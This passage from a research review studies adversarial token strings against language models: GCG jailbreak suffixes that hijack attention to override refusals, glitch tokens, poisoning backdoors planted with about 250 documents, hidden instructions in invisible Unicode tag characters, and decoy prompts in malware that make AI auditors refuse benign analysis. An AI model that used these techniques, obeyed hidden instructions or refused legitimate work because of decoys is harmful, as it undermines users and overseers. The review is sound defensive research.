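| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.61 | 9.80 | 57% | 62% |

Without replacements, GPT-2's loss was 3.92. HotFlip was bound to do well on loss because that was its objective. It also changed the output more in all six models, though this difference was much smaller than the difference in loss.

Chan and colleagues compared GPT-2's hidden states using two measures. Centered kernel alignment scores how similar two sets of hidden states are, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the states vary along. HotFlip reduced similarity to the clean hidden states more than random tokens did, and it also increased intrinsic dimension more. Because the positions were the same, the choice of tokens must explain the difference.

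Chan and colleagues stress that agreement between these measures doesn't establish a unique mechanism. HotFlip may do the same kind of damage as random replacement, but more of it per token. When they replaced 50% of GPT-2's tokens at random, the output changed by 67%, slightly more than when HotFlip replaced 30%. Comparing hidden states at equal levels of damage would help show whether optimised tokens also cause a different kind of damage. The experiment concerns interference, because HotFlip was not used to produce a particular output.

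They also studied attention heads, the units within a layer that each gather information from other tokens. Using activation patching, they ran GPT-2 on text with random replacements, inserted one head's output from a run on the original text, and measured how much of the damage this undid. Copying heads, which tend to make the model predict the tokens they attend to, generally undid more. The rank correlation between a head's copying tendency and the damage it undid was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffled text.

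Patching shows that a head's output affects the result, but the correlation doesn't show that copying is the reason. Chan and colleagues found that the correlation remained after they accounted for each head's layer and the size of its weights. They still don't claim that copying plays a causal role, because these heads might just be more influential in general.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) more directly compares strings that do have a target with random text. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a small number of active features from a large learned dictionary. Feature overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. Suffixes optimised on different models to overcome refusals had an average overlap of 0.36 with each other, but only 0.09 with random text. If both sets are the same size,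 two optimised suffixes share about half of their strongest features, while an optimised suffix and random text share about a sixth.

So optimised suffixes have something in common that random strings lack. The paper presents this as an explanation for why they transfer between models, but the suffixes may overlap simply because they were all optimised for the same goal. A better test would check whether suffixes that transfer overlap more than those that don't.

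### How a suffix outweighs a request

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) intervened directly in a model's computation to find out how such suffixes overcome refusals. They ran GCG 1,200 times on Google's Gemma 2 2B, optimising each suffix for a single harmful request. Most suffixes also worked on more than 2% of 741 requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

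The suffix comes after the request and before the template tokens that open the model's turn. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to those template tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of the attacks failed. This is not very surprising, because the model predicts the first word of its reply from the last template token, which has no access to the suffix once attention is blocked.

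In a second version of the test, Ben-Tov and colleagues started the reply with words of agreement, so the suffix no longer had to produce them. They also left later tokens free to attend to the suffix. For most suffixes, the block still made over 60% of the attacks fail. The suffix must therefore do more through the template tokens than make the model start by agreeing.

They then tried the reverse with 300 pairs of successful and failed attacks on the same request. Copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. Some of the failed attacks had used random suffixes. The attention output at these few tokens is therefore usually enough to determine whether the model complies.

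To measure how strongly part of a prompt influences the last template token, Ben-Tov and colleagues used a dominance score. If y is the total output of an attention layer at that token, and y_T is the part that comes from a set of tokens T, the score is

D_T = (y_T · y) / ‖y‖²

The scores of all the tokens add up to one, so if a suffix scores 0.9, the rest of the prompt contributes only 0.1 in the direction of the total. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared optimised suffixes with random characters and words, irrelevant sentences, formatting instructions and handwritten attacks. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the optimised suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as any of the others. In some layers, the optimised suffixes accounted for nearly all of the output and the request contributed almost nothing. Random suffixes didn't displace the request in this way.

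Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance scores. The rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, so dominance explains only part of why some suffixes work on more requests than others. The relationship also appeared among attacks the model refused, so it isn't just a side effect of the model complying.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested an intervention that doesn't require knowing where the suffix is. Among the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens, they cut the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. This lowered the success rate of a set of attacks from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by about two points at most. The suffixes came from searches on undefended models, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better.

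The interventions are good evidence that these suffixes work by outweighing the request at a few critical positions, but they cover only one search method and one goal, mostly on one small model. They measure how much the suffix contributes, but not what it represents inside the network. A string that has to make the model produce a particular sentence must also supply that sentence's content.

### Learned associations or untrained territory

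Optimised strings may work through associations between words that the model learned in training. On this reading, the search finds fragments that activate the right associations without the grammar people would use. Alternatively, the strings may exploit regions of the input space that training never shaped. The network still computes a result for sequences unlike any text in its training data, and the search would then be finding sequences for which that result happens to suit the attacker.

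Several observations suggest that the strings work through learned associations. Topic words appear in the strings, tokens such as "Phoenix" keep their meaning, and deleting or replacing tokens has similar effects on natural prompts. The strings also transfer between models with different weights, which fits this explanation because models trained on similar text should learn similar associations.

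Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested this kind of transfer. They shuffled a sentence's words, inserted special characters, and searched for the garbled version from which two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could best reconstruct the original. They then gave the garbled text to five other models and asked ordinary questions about its content. For passages about invented people and things, the models answered 98% of questions correctly with the original text, 80% with the version found by the search, and 54% with the shuffled starting version. For simple mathematics problems, the figures were 88%, 54% and 27%.

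The search had added something beyond the original keywords that unrelated models could use, since the shuffled version contained those keywords too. The result shows that text can look like gibberish and still carry meaning. It doesn't show that every optimised string does, because these strings began as real sentences and the search rewarded preserving their meaning.

The second reading also has evidence in its favour. Most token pairs in Rakotonirina and colleagues' strings never occurred in training, and optimised strings are about as improbable as random ones. The low overlap that Kervadec and colleagues found, the divergence in the middle layers and the unusual dominance of GCG suffixes suggest that the network is operating outside its normal range. The fragility of many strings also fits this reading, because there is no reason to expect an accidental effect to survive a small change.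 But natural prompts can be fragile too, and a novel combination of tokens can still activate familiar associations.

Kervadec and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on three versions of OPT-1.3b with random, untrained weights, and the resulting strings had 0% accuracy in nearly all cases. Training is therefore necessary for strings to retrieve facts, but an untrained network has no facts to retrieve. The experiment doesn't show whether a string could make such a network produce an arbitrary output.

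The two readings may also explain different parts of a string's effect. A string could use learned associations to supply the subject of an output and an abnormally strong signal to suppress a refusal. This would explain why the evidence for learned associations comes mostly from strings that reproduce ordinary text, while the evidence for abnormally strong signals comes from attacks on safety training.

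Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions and answers, either keeping the natural instructions or replacing them with optimised versions, random tokens or nothing. If the optimised strings carry meaning, training on them should work better than training on random tokens. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama 3 70B scored 74.8% after training on natural instructions, 69.3% with optimised ones, 66.8% with random tokens and 55.9% with none. But Llama 3 8B scored lowest, at 53.0%, with natural instructions and highest, at 60.4%, with none, so the test isn't a dependable measure of meaning.

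A cleaner experiment would train small models from scratch. Half would learn from texts in which the invented town of Velm is known for glass, and half from otherwise identical texts in which it is known for cheese. The models in each half would start from different random weights. The experimenter would search for strings that make each model write "glass", excluding strings that contain the word or its fragments, and then test every string on all the other models, with random strings as a baseline.

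If the strings use learned associations, some should contain pieces of "Velm". They should also work on other models trained on the glass texts, even with different starting weights, but not on models trained on the cheese texts. If the strings exploit untrained regions, success should depend mainly on the starting weights, so a string should often fail on a model trained on the same texts from different starting weights. Repeating the search, this time for strings that overcome a trained refusal, would show whether the answer differs for attacks on safety training.

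## Under-trained tokens, planted triggers and cases from systems in use

The effects of under-trained tokens and planted triggers result directly from the training data. They are fairly predictable, but they occur only with particular strings and provide little evidence about strings drawn at random.

### How a token can miss its training

Developers normally build the tokenizer separately from the model, and often from a smaller collection of text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that under-trained tokens were most common in models whose training text differed from the tokenizer's. For example, if a username occurs thousands of times in the tokenizer's text, byte-pair encoding gives it its own vocabulary entry. If the developers then leave that text out of the model's training data, the entry stays in the vocabulary but the model is never trained on it.

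A single document can be enough to create such a token. StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, has a token for "Ostschwizertütsch", a Swiss German dialect. Land and Bartolo traced it to one file of solutions to a Wordle game. Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. It built a token for "TheNitrome" as a step towards one for the username "TheNitromeFan", and kept both. The tokenizer uses the longer token whenever the full name appears, so the model rarely sees the shorter one.

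Most of the models that Land and Bartolo examined store two vectors for each token, an embedding for reading it and another vector for producing it. If a token never appears in the training input, only weight decay, a setting that shrinks the model's weights slightly at each training step, can change its embedding. If weight decay removes one part in 100,000 per step, less than 1% of the embedding's original length is left after 500,000 steps. Without weight decay, the embedding keeps its arbitrary starting value.

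The producing vector does change, because softmax compares every token in the vocabulary at every step. For token j with score uⱼ and probability pⱼ, the gradient of the loss L is

∂L/∂uⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 if j is the correct next token and 0 if it isn't. For a token that is never correct, the gradient is always positive, so training keeps pushing its score down. The model ends up with an almost empty representation of the token as input and a strong habit of never producing it as output.

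### SolidGoldMagikarp

In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported a set of strange tokens in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which includes the leading space. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), this was the first systematic account of such tokens. The tokens' embeddings lay close to the average of all token embeddings. When asked to repeat the tokens, the models could not do so correctly and instead substituted other words, evaded the request or insulted the user.

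Readers soon worked out where many of the tokens had probably come from. SolidGoldMagikarp and several others were usernames from a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments, so their names were common in raw Reddit data. But a developer would have had good reason to remove comments containing only numbers before training a model. ChatGPT sometimes treated the usernames as numbers, which fits this explanation and suggests that a little of the forum remained in the training data.

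One reader reproduced the substitutions and the replies that broke off early, but not the insults. The same reader found that some replies that looked like evasions apparently occurred because the model processed the token as if nothing were there. When asked "What is 龍喚士?", ChatGPT replied that the question lacked information, and when asked to repeat the question, it wrote "What is?"

Some people also noticed that prompts with these tokens could give different answers when rerun at temperature zero. Others then saw the same variation with ordinary prompts and attributed it to rounding in OpenAI's calculations. Only that comparison showed that the strange tokens weren't responsible.

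### Auditing a whole vocabulary

Rumbelow and Watkins had found their tokens by exploring a few models. Land and Bartolo automated the search. Their method first sets aside tokens that no typed text can produce and tokens that contain only part of a character. It then ranks the rest by how untrained their vectors look. In models with separate reading and producing vectors, a very short embedding is a warning sign. In models that use one vector for both, the method averages the vectors of tokens known to be unused and measures how far each token's vector e points away from this average u:

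distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near zero means the token's vector points in nearly the same direction as those of the unused tokens. Finally, Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary by giving the model repetitive prompts that should make it produce each token. They counted a token as confirmed as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in all of these prompts.

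They checked the 2% cutoff on OLMo v1.7, a model with public training data. Testing 49,575 of its tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and testing only the 2% shortlist confirmed 175. The rankings also closely followed how often each token occurred in the training data.

The table gives results for some of the models. The shares are confirmed tokens divided by the size of the vocabulary.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
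|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 639 | 32 | 0.10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 | 0.36% |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 | 1.35% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |

The count of 178 for OLMo differs slightly from the 175 in the check of the cutoff.

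GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, but OLMo has almost 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. The tokenizer's developers built it from the same text they used to train GPT-NeoX, while OLMo was trained on other data. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokenizer and has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. SolidGoldMagikarp was confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The same string can therefore be a glitch token in one model and harmless in another.

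Some of the shares are probably too low. More than two thirds of Qwen1.5's shortlist were under-trained, so many more such tokens probably fell below the cutoff.

The shares also let us roughly estimate how often a random string contains a glitch token. For 20 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the chance is about 7% with Llama 3's share and 24% with Qwen1.5's. A few glitch tokens may therefore explain some of the more extreme results in experiments that draw strings from the vocabulary. Someone typing at random on a keyboard, however, is very unlikely to spell a long under-trained token such as "useRalative".

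The audit measures whether a model can produce a token, not whether the token harms its arithmetic or other output. Failing to repeat one string isn't broadband interference, and it isn't targeted steering either, because the person who types the token can't choose what the model writes instead. StarCoder2 has a more predictable flaw. Its tokenizer lacks an entry for one rare byte and replaces that byte with the marker that ends a document. Anyone who knows this can insert the marker by including the byte, but the effect comes from a configuration error, not from anything the model learned.

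Under-trained tokens may still be useful in a search for strings that steer a model. Land and Bartolo point out that several of those they found in Llama 2 had appeared in earlier work on steering its outputs. Melamed and colleagues found that optimised prompts contain rarer tokens than natural prompts, which is consistent with this.

### Commercial models and newer audits

Without access to the weights, Land and Bartolo could only test commercial models by asking them to repeat suspicious strings. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of them. They produced different text and then could not distinguish it from the original string, or they began repeating themselves. GPT-4o has a different tokenizer with its own problem tokens, including several that seem to come from Chinese advertisements. Some candidates from Claude 2's tokenizer caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude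 3.

The failures can also help show which model another was derived from. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2 models. This fitted other evidence that Mistral had derived it from Llama 2 70B.

Later work has concentrated on better ways to find these tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* describes GlitchHunter, a detector from 2024 that looks for dense clusters of embeddings. Its developers used it in a study of 182,517 tokens across seven models. GlitchMiner, from 2025, doesn't assume that glitch tokens have a particular kind of embedding. It uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model most uncertain about what comes next, as measured by the entropy of its predictions:

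H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy is zero if the model assigns all probability to one next token and highest if it assigns every token the same probability. The search resembles GCG, but it looks for tokens that confuse the model rather than tokens that produce a chosen output.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* also warns against calling every odd vocabulary entry a glitch token. Its method found clusters of ethically concerning words in Qwen2.5-1.5B that seem to have been too common in training rather than too rare.

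*GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs glitch tokens by splitting their text into different tokens, without changing the model's weights. In principle, a model that cannot process " SolidGoldMagikarp" as one token should be able to process it in pieces such as "Solid" and "Gold", which appeared often in its training data. If so, the problem lies in the single vocabulary entry rather than in the letters a person types.

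### Planted triggers

To plant a trigger, an attacker chooses a string and an effect, then adds training examples that connect the two. In a GCG search, by contrast, the model is fixed and the attacker has to find a string that works. Any string can serve as a planted trigger, including an ordinary word.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how many poisoned examples it takes to plant a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), they trained models from scratch to write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. According to Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM*, the trigger was "sudo", a common computer command. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger,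 then 400 to 900 random tokens.

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table gives their share of the training text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of the text in 250 poisoned documents |
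|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

They also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination from three random starting points, which made 72 models in total.

Souly and colleagues tested each model by having it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, at temperature 1, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. They took an increase of more than 50 as a sign of clearly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, the attack failed. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than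 their share of the data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the additional clean text.

The trigger in this experiment is a short fixed string, and the random tokens appear in the training documents and the output. The attacker decides in advance that the output will be gibberish, so this is targeted steering even though nobody chooses the exact tokens.

In a second experiment, the trigger made Pythia-6.9B switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed the model's training from a halfway point and mixed in poisoned examples at various rates. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they tested strings that looked similar to the trigger, the model normally kept writing in English. This control is stricter than a matched random baseline because it shows that the model responds to the trigger and not to any unusual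 string in the same place.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed. The researchers got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

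These results don't show that 250 web pages could plant a trigger in a current chatbot. The largest model Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and they didn't test whether a trigger planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, and they describe earlier research on persistence as inconclusive.

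Researchers can sometimes find very direct evidence that a trigger came from particular training data. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which takes insecure code written by a model and searches for the training files that led the model to write it. Its developers, from the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas, hid a small number of poisoned examples among more than a million Python files. CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of them, and removing the files it found brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Rando and Vaiter offered no such evidence for their "natural backdoors".

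A planted trigger is very hard to find by drawing strings at random. For a trigger of three tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the chance of drawing it is one in 3 × 10¹³ per attempt. Similar strings don't set off the planted behavior, so the output may contain no near misses to guide a search.

### What a report from a live system can show

Laboratory experiments don't show whether token strings work on commercial services, which may have filters and hidden system prompts. A report from a live system can show that something happened there at least once, but usually not how often it happens or what caused it.

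People rarely report strings that seem to do nothing. Suppose 100,000 people paste random characters into a chatbot, and one reply in 5,000 would have been bizarre anyway. If everyone who gets a bizarre reply posts a screenshot and nobody else does, the public sees 20 apparent successes and no failures, even though the strings had no effect. Most such reports also lack a control, such as the same request without the string or with another string of the same length. Later tests can't always supply one, because companies replace their models.

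### A published suffix and a repeated word

In July 2023, the programmer Simon Willison tested ChatGPT with one of the suffixes that Zou and colleagues had just published. He reports in a short note, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Willison, 2023), that the suffix worked as they had described. This outside check shows that the effect did not depend on the researchers' own software.

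The note describes one success and no comparison without the suffix, so on its own it is weak evidence of how often the suffix worked. It is credible mainly because Zou and colleagues had tested GPT-3.5 with and without their strings and found a very large difference.

A few months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues described a different failure in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever. After many repetitions, the model sometimes drifted into unrelated text. Some of that text matched documents on the web word for word, which showed that the model had memorised parts of its training data.

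The prompt was a readable instruction, but the long row of identical words that followed was close to meaningless. Nasr and colleagues were looking for a particular kind of failure and could cause it often enough to collect a large amount of memorised text, although they couldn't choose which passage would appear. The case is therefore evidence that very unusual text can push a commercial model out of its normal behaviour, but not that someone can use such text to dictate an answer.

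### Text filled with invisible characters

The Gibberifier is a free web tool that fills text with thousands of invisible Unicode characters. Its maker announced it on the discussion site Hacker News in late 2025 and suggested using it, for example, to keep students from giving essay questions to a chatbot. He claimed that a single treated word was enough to stop most language models from responding coherently.

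Users tested the claim in the discussion, which frontpage reproduces. One user treated the word "Test" and asked six models what it meant. ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 worked it out, and Grok 4 refused. This is poor support for the claim about single words.

Longer texts caused more trouble. When the same user treated a short sentence, Gemini read it correctly, Claude refused, and Llama described it as jumbled characters. ChatGPT replied in Cyrillic letters and explained how to convert the text. Another user gave Gemini a treated essay question about dragons and got answers about physics and video games, but also found that Gemini's input box sometimes kept only the first paragraph. A third user reported that GPT-5, in reasoning mode, removed the invisible characters with a short program and read the rest.

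The tool's maker estimated that models failed nearly 100% of the time when he built it and about 95% of the time later. He said about half of them noticed something was wrong and asked the user to fix it. He did not give the number of trials or define failure. No one seems to have tested the tool independently with repeated runs and a control.

Even a careful count of failures would be hard to interpret, because the tool does more than add noise. It replaces about ten letters with Cyrillic lookalikes. It also added a hidden English instruction not to mention the hidden characters and to give a stock reply if the model had trouble. Qwen3 answered the treated sentence with "Working on this", which is close to the wording of that instruction. The user at first thought the instruction was part of Qwen's system prompt, until someone else found it in the tool's output.

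The instruction was written in Unicode tag characters, which software can read but people can't see. Each one corresponds to an ordinary keyboard character, and its number is that character's number plus 917,504, so "A" (65) becomes 917,569. Microsoft (2026), in a report on hidden text in email, explains that the flag emoji for Wales uses the same characters to spell "gbwls" after a plain flag.

So a string that looks empty may contain a plain English command. To separate the effects of the command and the invisible filler, a tester would have to run each without the other. Zhuo and colleagues' experiments with invisible characters make it plausible that the filler alone can do harm, but not that anyone could use it to control the answer.

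Criminals also use tag characters to get phishing emails past filters. In February 2026, a Microsoft search for emails containing hidden instructions to AI systems began to pick up many finance-themed phishing messages that used the characters this way. An invisible character in the middle of a suspicious word can stop a simple filter from recognising it, even though the recipient sees nothing unusual. This works against software that matches text, whether or not a language model is involved.

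### Phishing emails padded with harmless text

Other phishing emails contain large amounts of hidden but readable text. In May 2026, Luke Wescott and Anna Bertiger of the email security company Sublime Security described messages that concealed an Adidas newsletter or an entire romance novel in tiny type. The senders apparently hoped that an AI filter would judge the email by the harmless text that made up most of it. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct cases in one week, but said, "We did not see it work".

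A later report suggests the opposite. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, contains an AI-generated summary of findings by Barracuda, another security company. According to the summary, Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text, and the method got past both traditional and AI-based filters.

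The two accounts may describe different filters and different emails. But the number of emails doesn't show that the padding helped. If a filter misses 0.3% of ordinary phishing emails, 3,000 out of a million will get through without padding. To measure the effect, someone has to send the same emails with and without the padding.

*Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks* (2026), a research poster, reports a small comparison of attacks on a phishing detector. The detector caught 99.7% of the original emails. When the researchers added harmless words such as "meeting" and "thanks" at the beginning, it caught 95.9%, missing about 14 times as many emails as before. With the words at the end, it caught 99.0%. Detection fell furthest, to 88.0%, when a language model rewrote the emails in a polished style.

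Padding can therefore help an email get past at least one detector, and the position of the padding matters. But a romance novel and the word "meeting" have ordinary meanings, which is why an attacker would expect them to make an email look innocent. If they fooled a classifier, that would be evidence about the effect of misleading text rather than gibberish.

### Alarming words in computer code

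Some programmers now try to make AI systems refuse to look at their code. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) describes a script, used by hackers who target Ukraine, that contained a comment with a request for help with a nuclear weapon. The comment had no function in the program. The security company ESET, which discovered it, believes the attackers wanted an AI system to react to the comment and stop analysing the script. ESET gives no figure for how often this worked.

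*Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, 2026) reported a more elaborate example in October 2026. The researcher had examined 10,000 websites for scripts that identify visitors by small differences in how their browsers draw images. One script had functions whose names referred to poisons and suicide, which have nothing to do with identifying browsers. It also contained a long string of invisible characters, which decoded to a message that claimed to suspend all safety rules and requested help with several kinds of serious harm. The message also mentioned the Tiananmen Square protests, probably to trigger censorship in Chinese models.

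Veritas asked OpenAI's model Astra to make the script readable and explained that the names were probably a trick. Astra refused, citing safety risks in biological research. It also refused with a setting called Daybreak Blue switched on. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, complied with the same prompt despite the references to Tiananmen Square.

Astra's stated reason makes it likely that the alarming words caused the refusal, but veritas doesn't report a trial without them. Replacing the function names with neutral ones and deleting the hidden text, separately and together, would show which mattered. Repeating each version would show how consistent the refusals were. Comparing Astra with GLM-5.3 can't answer these questions, because the models were trained differently and may also have different external filters.

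If the words did cause the refusal, the script achieved a form of targeted steering, since it was presumably written to cause one, and it did so with language that the model decoded. The long invisible string was English text in a simple code, although it looked like gibberish.

Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) ran a controlled test of such readable decoys by adding misleading comments to 100 known malicious or abusive scripts and comparing how often seven models detected the scripts.
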